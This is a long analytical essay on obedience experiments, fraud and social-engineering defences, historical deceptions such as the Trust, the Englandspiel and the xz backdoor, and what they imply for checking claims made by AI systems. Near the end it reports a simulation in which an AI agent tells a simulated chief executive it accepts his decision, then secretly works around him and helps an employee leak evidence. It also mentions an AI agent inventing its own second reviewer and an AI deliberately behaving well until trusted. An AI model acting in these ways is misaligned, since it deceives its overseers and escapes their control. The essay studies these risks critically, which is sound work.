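The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published the first experiment in 1966. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher calling himself Dr Smith phoned 22 nurses who had never met him. He asked each one to find and give a patient 20 milligrams of Astroten, a drug the researchers had invented. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. A hidden observer had to stop 21 of the 22 nurses on their way to the patient.

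The nurses needed no special knowledge to refuse, because the limit was on the label and hospital rules did not allow them to give medication on a phoned order. But in interviews soon afterwards, about half of the 21 said they hadn't noticed the overdose, and the rest had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. They also said that doctors often gave orders by phone and got very annoyed if a nurse refused. Staff broke the rule so often that a phoned order no longer seemed suspicious.

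In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a version closer to everyday hospital work. They phoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, a sedative the nurses knew well. The caller used the name of a real doctor, and the nurses could consult colleagues.

Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so their result can't show which one mattered. The doctor's name probably didn't cause the refusals, since a name the nurses recognised should have made the order more believable. The remaining explanations are the familiar drug and the chance to consult colleagues, or perhaps the 11 years between the experiments, during which nurses may have become more willing to question doctors. Both experiments were also small.

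Having colleagues in the room is not enough if nobody speaks up. In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, 48 hospital teams tried to resuscitate a child. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug treatment, and exactly half the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to obey if their members challenged one another poorly or if the actor behaved more hierarchically. Simply Psychology considers this study more trustworthy than either phone experiment.

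People also overestimate how well they would resist. Hofling's team described the phone call to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. Most of the 33 were students, and none had an impatient doctor on the phone, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between what nurses predict and what they do. Still, a hospital that relied on its nurses' confidence would have badly overestimated its safety.

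### When somebody else objects

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which he ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962, offer better evidence about dissent because he tried many versions. Volunteers were told to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer in a memory test, rising from 15 volts to 450. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In the version that Milgram (1963) published first, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts. In another version, where volunteers could hear the man shouting to be let out, 25 of 40 did.

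In one later version, the volunteer worked alongside two other "teachers", both actors. One refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only 4 of the 40 volunteers went on to 450 volts. The actors had shown that a person could refuse without terrible consequences, and had made clear that they thought the shocks were wrong.

In another version, two experimenters in identical coats took turns giving the instructions. At 150 volts, when the man first protested strongly, one told the volunteer to stop and the other said to go on. According to Milgram's 1974 book, none of the 20 volunteers reached 450 volts, and 18 stopped as soon as the experimenters disagreed.

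Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, went back to the archive and counted 4 of 20 volunteers as obedient in the same version. That version had two parts, and they used the second because the first ended at 150 volts, before all the volunteers had had a chance to defy the experimenter. Either figure is far below the usual obedience rate. Across 21 versions with 740 volunteers, rebelling peers and disagreeing experimenters were each associated with less obedience, even after accounting for the other differences between versions.

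People were much less likely to heed an objection from someone who had lost their authority. In another version of Milgram's experiment, the two experimenters tossed a coin and the loser took the place of the man receiving shocks. At 150 volts he demanded to be let out, and his colleague ordered the volunteer to continue. Thirteen of 20 volunteers went on to the end, about the same share as when the victim was a stranger. When both experimenters had equal rank, some volunteers tried to find out which was in charge. Similarly, if a fraudster convinces a victim that the bank's own staff are corrupt, the victim no longer regards the bank as an authority by the time it objects.

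Knowing about electricity helped at least one volunteer resist the experimenter's reassurance. When the experimenter told him that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage, he replied that he was an electrical engineer and knew what shocks did to people. He then refused to go on. Like the nurses who knew Valium, he could judge the claim from his own knowledge.

Comparisons between these versions are less reliable than they appear. Milgram thought of new versions as he went along, and each had only 20 or 40 volunteers. Haslam and colleagues note that the experimenter often went beyond his script, and that many volunteers seem to have doubted the set-up. *The Obedience Experiments* (Gibson, 2019) describes an early criticism by Martin Orne and Charles Holland, who thought the experimenter's calm revealed that nobody was in pain. If volunteers who saw through the pretence carried on and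 those who believed it stopped, Milgram's figures are a poor measure of obedience. In that case, a rebelling peer might have led volunteers to stop partly by making the danger seem real.

Rebelling peers also reduced obedience in a different setting. The Dutch psychologists Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers told volunteers to make increasingly upsetting remarks to someone taking a test for a job, until the applicant failed. In the two basic versions of the experiment, 83% and 91% of volunteers made all the remarks. Fewer did so when two peers rebelled, but telling volunteers about the experiment in advance made no difference.

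### Warning people in advance

A different kind of warning did help in an experiment at a Dutch university. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullee, Montoya and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their keys. Half the employees, chosen at random, had received information beforehand about such tricks and how to counter them. Of these employees, 37.0% handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others. Half the visitors also used authority to persuade people, which made no significant difference.

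Jan-Willem Bullee told the University of Twente (2017) that employees often handed the visitor their whole bunch of keys, including house and car keys, rather than just the one requested. Like the nurses, academics expected to do much better. *Psychological manipulation*, Bullee's article for the British security research centre CREST, describes a survey of researchers in the Netherlands in which only 3% said they would hand a stranger their office key.

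In a related experiment, a caller asked university employees to install software from a website. In the version Bullee and colleagues published in 2016, the caller used a small protective cover story, saying that the employee's computer was sending out spam and that the software would fix it. According to CREST, 40% of untrained employees installed the software, compared with 17% of trained employees. In the 2016 results, the benefit of training was present after one week but gone after two.

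The warning probably worked better than the one Meeus and Raaijmakers gave because it described a trick and told people what to do about it. Their volunteers learned what was coming, but nobody told them to refuse. Turning away a visitor is also easier than walking out of an experiment you have agreed to join.

Even the warned employees would not have kept a determined intruder out. If 37% of them give up their keys, an intruder who asks three people has about a 75% chance of getting at least one set, provided nobody raises the alarm after the first request. An organisation therefore also needs checks that still work after one person has believed the story.

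### Ringing back on your own number

In a call-back, you hang up and ring the supposed caller on a number you found yourself. Bank customers can use the number on their card, and most in the UK can also dial 159, which connects them to their own bank. When a supplier emails a company about a change to the supplier's bank details, the company's finance department rings the supplier on the number already on file, not the one in the email.

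A phone call can expose a false claim of authority if the number comes from an independent source. Calling the number in the letter from Yu and colleagues' invented government agency verified nothing, because the call reached the people who had written the letter. The McDonald's assistant manager who had obeyed Officer Scott for hours learned the truth as soon as she called her own manager.

Call-backs take a few minutes, and a real bank will not mind. It is hard to count the frauds they prevent, because someone who hangs up on a fraudster and rings the bank may never appear in the statistics, so the case for them rests mostly on how they work. A fraudster can imitate a bank's voice, letterhead or caller ID, but to defeat a proper call-back they would also have to intercept the customer's new call.

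### Matching the payee's name

For many years, British banks sent money using only the account number and branch code. Customers typed the payee's name, but the banks did not compare it with the name on the account. In 2020 the largest banks introduced Confirmation of Payee, which checks the name with the receiving bank before the payment goes through. The customer sees whether the name matches, nearly matches or does not match. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025.

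This should help against safe-account fraud, because the victim believes that the new account is in their own name or belongs to their bank. UK losses to callers posing as police or bank staff peaked in 2021, a year after the largest banks brought in the check. That doesn't show that the check failed, because fraud of many kinds was rising at the time and criminals could still use accounts at smaller firms that had not joined. Banks didn't assign the check to customers at random, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the warnings and advertising campaigns of the same years.

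The check can also raise doubts about honest payments. A builder may trade under one name and bank under another, and many people use a nickname or have changed their surname. Customers who often see a mismatch on an honest payment may start to ignore mismatches. A match proves only that the account belongs to the named person, who could still be a fraudster using their real name.

### Delaying the payment

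A delay works against urgency. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. Banks in Singapore use a delay that doesn't depend on suspicion. Since 2022, customers who set up a new phone to approve payments have had to wait at least 12 hours before using it for this. A thief who has tricked someone out of their login details has to wait as well, which gives the real customer a chance to notice.

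A delay gives the customer a chance to calm down, speak to someone else or ring the bank, but it does not test anything by itself. A fraudster who is still on the phone may use the time to reassure the customer.

The main drawback of fraud-detection software is that it also stops honest customers' payments. Because fraud is rare, even accurate software will stop many of them. Suppose that one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and that a bank's software catches nine frauds in ten but also flags one honest payment in every 1,000. For each fraud it caught, the bank would hold up about 11 honest payments. Some of these would be trivial, but others might be the deposit on a house or an employee's wages.

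UK banks must cover any interest or charges a customer owes because of such a delay. This gives banks a reason not to hold payments carelessly, but it won't compensate someone whose house purchase falls through. Delays therefore make most sense for large or unusual payments, where a mistake would be hard to undo and a day's wait usually does little harm.

### Training bank staff to step in

A bank employee can still question a payment when the customer has no doubts about it. AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, developed BankSafe, an online course that teaches bank and credit union staff to stop fraud before the money leaves. Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* describes a six-month trial at 500 branches of 82 institutions in 11 states. Researchers compared employees who had taken the course with those who had not.

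AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) announced that trained employees each saved 12 times as much money as untrained employees. McKnight's Senior Living gives the averages as $865 and $70. The trained group also reported suspected exploitation about four times as often.

Much of that difference came from one customer. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that trained staff stopped nearly $1 million from leaving older customers' accounts, including $500,000 for that one customer, while untrained staff stopped $54,384. Dividing each group's total by its average per employee suggests about 1,040 trained employees and 780 untrained ones, which fits the 1,816 employees that AARP says were in the pilot. Without that customer, the average for trained employees would drop from 12 times the untrained average to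 between five and six times.

That would still be a large effect. But if an untrained employee had happened to serve that customer and stopped the payment, the two groups would have looked much more alike. The higher reporting rate is a better sign that the course changed what people did, because it doesn't depend on the size of one payment.

More reports do not always mean more fraud caught, because a trained cashier may also question more customers who really are helping a grandchild or buying a car. The headline results leave out how often that happened. Some older customers will find the questions insulting, particularly if they think the cashier asked because of their age. These drawbacks seem acceptable if the cashier asks politely and the customer can resolve the concern in a few minutes.

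Because fraudsters coach their victims to lie to bank staff, a cashier can't rely on the customer's explanation alone. A well-trained cashier might ask to see who owns the account, or suggest that the customer ring a relative.

### Two ways to check Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff was a respected New York stockbroker and a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange. He also ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. When the FBI arrested him in December 2008, his clients' statements showed almost $65 billion that did not exist. Outsiders had worked out years earlier that something was wrong, but examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had looked at his business and missed the fraud.

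Madoff claimed to buy shares in some of America's largest companies and to limit his losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. Harry Markopolos worked for a Boston investment firm that wanted to offer something similar. Around 2000 he tried to reproduce Madoff's results using the strategy Madoff described, but couldn't.

Shares in large companies rise and fall with the market, so a fund that holds them should lose money in many months, even with some protection from options. Markopolos found that one large fund investing with Madoff had reported a loss in only seven of 174 months. He also calculated that protecting so much money would have required more options than existed. This second check compared Madoff's claims with the size of the options market, which he couldn't falsify the way he could his clients' statements.

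These tests did not reveal exactly what Madoff was doing. In a 2005 memo to the SEC, Markopolos offered two explanations. Madoff might have been illegally trading ahead of his brokerage customers' orders, or he might have been running a Ponzi scheme, which Markopolos thought much more likely. Either way, Madoff's account of his profits could not be true.

Aksia, a firm that advises investors on hedge funds, looked into Madoff's auditor, Friehling & Horowitz. A fund that manages billions of dollars normally uses a large accounting firm. Friehling & Horowitz had a tiny office in a New York suburb, and Aksia found that it had three employees: a secretary, a 78-year-old man who lived in Florida, and one active accountant. It was hard to see how they could have audited a business of that size. Aksia had other concerns, including the size of the options market, and advised its clients not to invest.

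The SEC had much greater powers. According to a 2009 report by its inspector general, it received six substantial complaints about Madoff over 16 years and carried out two investigations and three examinations. Its staff caught Madoff in contradictions but largely accepted his explanations and worked from documents he supplied. One team drafted a letter asking another regulator for independent records of Madoff's trades, but never sent it because they thought the reply would take too long to review.

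In May 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators the number of his account at the Depository Trust Company, the central organisation that holds shares for American brokers. He later told the inspector general that he had thought it was all over, since they only had to ask what was in the account. The investigators did not find out, but the inspector general's office did after his arrest. It found that in January 2005, when statements for just one of Madoff's clients showed about $2.5 billion in large-company shares, his firm held less than $18 million worth.

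The SEC's staff were mainly looking for illegal trading ahead of customers, and the right question is easier to see in hindsight. Their job was also harder than Aksia's in one respect, because a regulator needs evidence that will stand up in court. Aksia's clients could avoid Madoff on suspicion alone, and if Aksia was wrong, they would lose only the chance to invest in a good fund. But the need for evidence was a reason for the SEC to get the records from someone other than Madoff, and one request would probably have been enough.

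### Two deepfake calls

In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The messages concerned a large, secret acquisition. The impersonator then phoned, speaking with Vigna's southern Italian accent. He said he was using a different number because the matter was confidential, and that he needed help with a financial transaction.

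According to Bloomberg's report that month, the executive noticed something slightly mechanical about the voice. He apologised, said he needed to confirm the caller's identity, and asked for the title of the book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up. The voice was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person.

Earlier that year, an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in London. It mentioned a secret transaction, and at first he suspected fraud. He then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several other colleagues, but all of them were deepfakes. He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only when he later contacted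 head office.

The Arup employee was right to be suspicious, and he looked for more evidence. But the people he suspected had arranged the video call, so it only gave them a better chance to convince him. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance from existing footage, and that the fake colleagues gave him instructions without really talking to him. A question like the one about the book would probably have exposed them, as would a call to London on the number in the company directory.

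The Ferrari executive was speaking to one person, while the Arup employee seemed to be on a call with several colleagues, none of whom objected. Milgram's experiments suggest that one dissenting voice can make it much easier to refuse, but the fraudsters controlled every other voice on the Arup call.

### What the successful checks had in common

The evidence that exposed a false claim was usually something the speaker could not alter. The nurses in Rank and Jacobson's experiment knew what Valium did. Markopolos knew the size of the options market, and the Ferrari executive remembered a conversation. The SEC had more power to demand information than any of them, but it mostly used that power to ask Madoff for more documents. A second document, account or video call adds little if the person making the claim also controls it.

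The people who made these checks also asked about something specific, and they could recognise a wrong answer. Asking "Are you really the chief executive?" would have been useless, since any impostor can say yes, but the name of a book is harder to guess. Demir's test of the AI agent's code worked the same way, because he could run the code and see whether it did something harmful.

Neither the nurses nor Aksia had to prove that the speaker was lying before they acted. The nurses could leave the drug in the cabinet and ring the doctor later, and Aksia could advise its clients to put their money elsewhere. A check is much easier to use when it doesn't require proof, because a cautious person can refuse a request while admitting that it might be honest. Markopolos had good evidence, but he could not close Madoff's business himself and had to persuade the SEC to act.

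These cases make checking look more reliable than it is. Newspapers are more likely to report an executive who catches an impostor with a clever question than one who asks a clever question and still gets fooled. The experiments avoid this problem, but most of them were small, and several changed more than one thing at a time. There is good evidence that people resist more often when they have relevant knowledge, somebody else who objects or a recent warning, but much weaker evidence on how these compare.

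Some of the checks would also need to change if an AI system were making the claim. The fraudsters who called the Ferrari executive had no way of knowing about the book, but an AI assistant with access to the company's email might have known its title if Vigna had ever mentioned it in writing. A bank can use its payment records to check what a stranger says on the phone, but those records are poor evidence against an AI that has permission to edit them. Anyone relying on a check would first have to find out what the AI can read and change.

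## Why did some checks fail?

People who believe a false story have often tried to check it. In the winter of 1925–26, a Russian exile spent six weeks in the Soviet Union to find out whether an anti-communist underground existed. He left convinced that it did, because the secret police had arranged his tour. In other cases, a check gave the right answer but nobody acted on it. Sometimes an attacker passed the check by behaving well for years. Some people had no check, only advice to be careful.

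### The deceiver controlled the evidence

More than a million opponents of the Bolsheviks left Russia around the end of the civil war. From 1921 to 1927, the Soviet secret police used a false underground movement, the Monarchist Association of Central Russia, to mislead them. The conspirators called it the Trust in coded letters. In *The Trust*, Roth (2025) describes a long dispute among historians over whether the police invented the association or took over a real one.

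The Trust's spokesman abroad was Alexander Yakushev, a Soviet official who had also served the tsar. In November 1921 he told a monarchist in Estonia that he opposed the regime. "He thinks just as we do," the exiles wrote to Berlin. Soviet agents intercepted the letter, which *The Trust* (Rid, 2020) quotes. The police arrested Yakushev and pressed him into working for them. They could then send the exiles a man who had really held the opinions he professed.

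Wraga (1950), who had run the Russian desk of Polish intelligence, writes in *The 'Trust'* that the police told Yakushev to say patriots were gradually taking over the Soviet state from within. He was also to say that a foreign invasion would only unite Russians behind the Bolsheviks, so the exiles should give up terrorism and leave all spying inside Russia to the Trust. With this protective cover story, Yakushev was mainly asking the exiles to do nothing, and any who agreed gave up their means of checking the story. Another Soviet agent kept the members' names vague, citing the rules of conspiracy, according to a CIA compilation that Gates (1988), then the agency's deputy director, sent to a researcher.

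Sidney Reilly had spied for Britain and plotted to overthrow the Bolsheviks in 1918. They sentenced him to death, but he escaped. Harris (1985), in *The Trust*, quotes him as saying that his one goal was to give his life to help free Russia. In January 1925 an old friend, a British intelligence officer in Estonia, asked him to help judge how strong the Trust was. The friend had heard about it from Maria Shultz, a relative of the exiled general Alexander Kutepov. She worked for the Trust without knowing who ran it, and had convinced the friend that it was preparing to start a revolution within two years.

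Reilly therefore heard the story from people who shared his enemy and believed it themselves. In September 1925 he met Yakushev in Finland and agreed to a short trip to meet the Trust's political council. He crossed the border at a point the secret police controlled, and they captured him. He probably died that November.

Yakushev had also won over Kutepov's sceptical representative in Helsinki by keeping a promise to get the man's brother out of Russia. The police let the brother go in August and caught Reilly in September. A test like this is only useful if a deceiver would lose more by passing it than the deception would gain them.

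Richard Spence, a historian Roth quotes, thinks that Reilly never believed in the Trust and that Soviet writers later exaggerated its success. The prospect of business deals may have attracted Reilly as much as politics did. Roth thinks Spence goes too far, since Reilly walked into the trap despite any doubts he had.

Reilly's disappearance made exiles suspicious of the Trust, as did the fate of Boris Savinkov, another prominent opponent of the Bolsheviks. The police had lured Savinkov to Russia in 1924 with a second false movement. He had insisted on sending one of his own followers to Moscow first, but the police stage-managed that visit as well.

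To restore the Trust's reputation, they invited the journalist Vasily Shulgin to look for his son, who had disappeared in Crimea in 1920. Shulgin had met Yakushev in 1922 with two other representatives of the exiled general Pyotr Wrangel. He believed Yakushev, but his colleague Nikolai Chebyshev thought Yakushev's monarchism was too pat for a man who had lived for years under Soviet rule, and called him a police stooge.

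Chebyshev tried to talk Shulgin out of the trip, but Shulgin was dissatisfied with newspaper reports about Russia. *Vasily Shulgin (1878–1976)* (Savino, 2020) quotes him as wanting to "put my fingers in wounds". He crossed the Polish border on 23 December 1925, visited Kiev, Moscow and Leningrad, and returned without difficulty on 6 February, though he had not found his son. He had seen Russia for himself, but people working for the Trust, some of them unknowingly, had looked after him and introduced him to the supposed conspirators.

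Yakushev suggested that Shulgin write a book. Shulgin worried that it might expose the underground, so Yakushev offered to have the Trust edit the text before publication. In trying to protect the movement, Shulgin gave the secret police control of his report on it. In *Three Capitals*, published in early 1927, he told readers that Russia was reviving and that Bolshevism was on its way out. That April, Eduard Opperput, who had managed the Trust's finances, fled to Finland and revealed who ran it. Shulgin had to add a postscript admitting that the police had duped him.

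His trip could hardly have exposed the Trust, because he depended on it for everything from crossing the border to meeting its members. General Kutepov had a better approach. According to Harris, he always sent some agents into Russia without telling the Trust. They could not see everything, but the Trust had less chance to arrange what they saw. Chebyshev had no secret information. He noticed only that Yakushev sounded too rehearsed. This was a good reason to look harder but not proof, since a real monarchist might have said the same things.

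### The check worked, but nobody acted on it

The Special Operations Executive (SOE) was a British wartime organisation that sent agents and weapons to resistance movements in occupied Europe. Its radio operators put agreed errors, called security checks, into their messages. If the Germans caught operators and forced them to transmit, they could leave the errors out to warn London.

On 6 March 1942 the Germans captured Huub Lauwers, a Dutch operator who had parachuted into the Netherlands four months earlier. They made him continue transmitting. He left out his security checks, but London accepted the messages as genuine. He also worked the letters CAU and GHT into the beginning and end of messages, and London still didn't react.

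The Germans used his radio to request more agents and supplies, and met them on arrival. They then used the new agents' radios in the same way, and invented resistance groups and acts of sabotage to report. They called this the Englandspiel, or England Game. It lasted until 1944. SOE lost more than 50 agents to it, only a handful of whom survived the war.

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, noticed that the Dutch messages contained no coding mistakes, while agents in other countries, working in haste and fear, made many. Marks later said he set a trap by sending a message too garbled for an ordinary agent to decode, and he got an answer. He also described how a British operator ended one transmission with HH, for "Heil Hitler", the usual German sign-off, and the supposed Dutch agent instantly replied with HH.

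In January 1943 Marks reported that the Germans probably held all or nearly all of SOE's agents in the Netherlands. His superior told him not to discuss his findings with anyone, and SOE did nothing for months. Marks is the main source for the traps he set, so his account may exaggerate the details, but the evidence that security checks were missing doesn't depend on his memory.

One explanation is that the checks were unreliable. Agents who were still free sometimes forgot them, and poor reception corrupted messages, so a missing check did not prove that the Germans had caught the agent. London could also be casual about omissions. When Gilbert Norman, a captured operator in France, left out one of his checks in 1943, London told him to be more careful, which showed the Germans that he had hidden a check from them. Forgetfulness could explain a few such messages, but not a long series from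 several operators whose coding was otherwise perfect.

The Dutch section also had reasons not to believe that its agents had been captured. The staff who judged the messages were reading about a growing resistance that they had helped to build. If the missing checks were a sign of capture, the staff had been sending people to the Germans. SOE was also competing with MI6, the older British intelligence service, and would have found such a disaster embarrassing. When Dutch trainees had earlier complained about lax security and recognisably British clothes, SOE confined them, and they signed an agreement to keep quiet about it.

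After the war, many Dutch people doubted that incompetence alone could explain so many deaths. Some suspected a traitor in London. Others thought the British had knowingly sacrificed the agents to mislead Germany about where the Allies would invade. This theory would explain why London ignored such obvious signs, and gaps in SOE's surviving records have helped it persist.

Historians doubt that this was a deliberate deception, because mistakes could explain the known facts. SOE made similar mistakes with captured radios in France, where it badly needed a real resistance. Nobody has produced an order for a deception, and a Dutch parliamentary inquiry after the war found serious errors but no evidence of betrayal. M. R. D. Foot, an official historian of SOE, blamed good German police work and "Anglo-Dutch incompetence in London".

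The Royal Air Force acted sooner than SOE. Its crews met no opposition on the way to the Netherlands but came under fire on the way home. It lost 12 aircraft in less than a year and suspended the flights after May 1943. Its commanders could act on the number of missing planes without deciding whether the agents were prisoners. They also had the power to stop the flights and, unlike SOE, had not spent a year building the Dutch networks.

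That autumn two of the captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and John Ubbink, escaped to Switzerland and told Dutch diplomats there what had happened. Hermann Giskes, the German officer in charge, then sent London a message in another agent's name, warning that both men now worked for Germany. When the two men reached London, the British imprisoned them until after the invasion of Normandy.

Giskes's message was a protective cover story, since he posed as a loyal agent guarding SOE against traitors. The British couldn't simply dismiss it, because the Germans did recruit captured agents. But the warning came through the same radio network that the two men said was in German hands. The British could have held the two men while testing the network.

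### Trust earned first, then spent

In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small improvements to xz, a free compression tool. Nearly 30,000 software packages for two popular versions of the Linux operating system used xz, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). The maintainer of xz, Lasse Collin, decided which changes to accept. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports no known malicious content in Jia Tan's first contributions.

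In 2022 an account called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to release new versions. Other accounts pressed him, and some suggested that he hand over the project. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby, that he had long-term mental health problems, and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. Many researchers suspect that these accounts were sock puppets, partly because they had little history and soon stopped posting. Nobody has publicly established who was behind them or Jia Tan.

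The complaints made Collin's job harder, and Jia Tan offered to make it easier. If one attacker controlled all the accounts, this was another story in which the same party created the problem and offered to solve it. Jia Tan never had to be rude or impatient because the other accounts already were.

By December 2022 Jia Tan could add changes to xz without Collin's help, and in March 2023 Jia Tan released a new version. Jia Tan also gained control of the project's website in January 2024, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). The next month Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers running the software.

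Jia Tan had written more than 500 changes across several projects. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found malicious code in only eight of the changes to xz, and *Beneath the Mask* (2025) reports that most of the apparently legitimate work is still in use. Collin had more than a year of accurate evidence of Jia Tan's ability, so he had not been careless in judging it.

Good work under supervision can't show how someone will act unsupervised. A person who wants more access has an incentive to behave well until they get it. A misaligned AI would have the same incentive, and it could do useful work for many projects at once. Months of reliable service are a good reason to give an AI more of the same tasks, but a weaker reason to stop reviewing its work.

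Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, found Jia Tan's backdoor by accident while testing a computer's performance in March 2024. He noticed that remote logins used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than they should, and he remembered some odd error messages from a few weeks earlier. He traced the problem to xz and published a warning on 29 March, before the new version had reached most Linux users.

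Freund had a measurement that Jia Tan had failed to control, and he was curious enough to pursue it. The discovery also took luck, since a more careful attacker might have avoided the half-second delay, and most people would not have investigated it.

It's harder to say how a project could have stopped Jia Tan earlier. Participants at a meeting on government software, described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), stressed the importance of knowing who develops software. That would help against a false name, but not against a real person who changes sides or an AI that openly identifies itself. Suspicious behaviour is also hard to spot, because an enthusiastic volunteer may take on as many jobs as Jia Tan did.

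*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several people review each piece of software, so that no maintainer can approve it alone. This seems more promising, provided the reviewers really are different people. The AI agent in the AISI incident invented its own second reviewer. Reviewing also takes time, which Collin didn't have. Companies that rely on such software would probably have to pay for some of the reviewing.

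### People were told to be careful, and nothing else changed

Warnings cost less than reviewers. *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks* (Junger, Montoya and Overink, 2017) tested warnings on visitors to a shopping district in a medium-sized Dutch town. The researchers asked people for their email address and nine of the 18 digits of their bank account number, and asked those who shopped online what they had bought and where.

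Some people first answered questions designed to remind them of online crime, while others received a warning not to share personal information. Neither approach reduced disclosure. Overall, about 79% of people gave their email address and 44% gave the bank digits. There were signs that the warning may have increased disclosure.

The shoppers may have thought the warning was about criminals and that the friendly person with a questionnaire was not one. Some may also have reasoned that half an account number was not much use to a thief. The experiment shows that people can hear a warning and still not apply it to the request in front of them, though it doesn't show that they will ignore every warning.

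More specific training worked better in the experiments on Dutch university employees, though its benefit soon faded. In one of these experiments, reported in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues phoned only 48 people. Bullée adds in his article for CREST that repeating the same message over and over is ineffective.

Larger trials have been discouraging. Most concern phishing, in which fraudsters send emails that trick people into clicking a link or revealing a password. In a 2025 study, Grant Ho and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation over eight months. On average, training lowered the rate at which employees fell for the emails by less than two percentage points.

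Daniele Lain and colleagues studied more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and published their results in 2022. Showing people a training page after they fell for a simulated phishing email did not make them more resistant, and may have made them less so. But employees kept using a button the company gave them for reporting suspicious emails throughout the study, and their reports were quick and accurate enough to help detect new attacks.

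The button let a few alert employees protect the rest, as long as somebody read their reports and blocked the email. An AI company that trains its staff to recognise manipulation could similarly give them an easy way to report a strange request from a model, through a system that the model can't read or edit.

### When is a better rule enough?

A better rule could probably have stopped the xz backdoor. If a second trusted person had needed to approve every change, Jia Tan would have had to deceive that person as well. The shoppers could also have followed a simple rule, such as never giving bank details to someone who approaches them.

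Shulgin would not have misled other exiles if he had followed a rule against vouching for a movement based on a tour it had guided. He might still have made the trip, because he was looking for his son and had already ignored people who told him the truth about Yakushev.

SOE already had a suitable rule, but the people who saw the missing checks could explain them away. SOE needed someone outside the Dutch section who would see every missing check and had the power to stop the flights. Similarly, SEC examiners found a good check when they drafted a request for Madoff's trading records, but nothing forced them to send it, and they never did.

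If SOE had stopped the flights after every missing check, some genuine agents who had forgotten their checks would have gone without weapons they needed. A less drastic first step was to ask agents to come home. SOE did ask, but the Germans could not allow it, and each time the agent supposedly met with some calamity before he could leave. One such accident was believable, but if SOE had decided in advance how many it would accept, the Dutch section would have found it harder to excuse any beyond that number.

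People who have been fooled may later reject honest help. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Trust Lives*, the exposure of the Trust discredited those who had believed in it and made others less willing to help the regime's opponents. After the Englandspiel, the British distrusted the whole Dutch resistance. When they landed an airborne division near Arnhem in September 1944, they ordered it not to cooperate with the resistance, which could have helped with the intelligence and communications the division badly needed.

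## How can someone test an AI's warning that might be true?

People who have learned to distrust AI systems may reject honest help, as the British rejected it in the Netherlands. An honest AI might report a real danger in the same words a deceptive AI would use.

Lynch and colleagues created a case like this in another of the simulations they published in July 2026. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the name Atlas and a job on a fictional Anthropic safety team, with access to staff messages, calendars and research files. Atlas found conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a model the company was about to release. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), Atlas emailed a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to go ahead. Atlas told him it respected his decision,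 then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it passed the evidence to a junior employee, Jenny, encouraged her to take it outside the company and helped her leak it.

In the scenario the conflicting results were real, and Atlas seems to have meant well. But a deceptive AI that wanted to stop the release for its own reasons could have sent Jenny much the same messages. Atlas had also just misled the chief executive about what it would do next, so it was not reliable even if its motives were good.

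Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to how often models will do this, though it still illustrates well the problem facing whoever receives the message.

### Why good intentions are hard to prove with words

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it doesn't directly help or hurt the speaker, though it can matter a great deal if somebody acts on it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when to believe such a statement, using the example of a firm hiring Sally. The firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, so the firm can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor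 her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the firm will learn nothing from her answer.

An AI's claim to be on your side doesn't by itself show that it is honest, because a deceptive AI would also want you to believe it. Similarly, a job applicant who wants the better-paid job has reason to say she is qualified whether or not she is.

Many speakers have interests that only partly match the listener's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a speaker can convey rough but not precise information, and that talk can be more informative when the two sides' interests are more alike.

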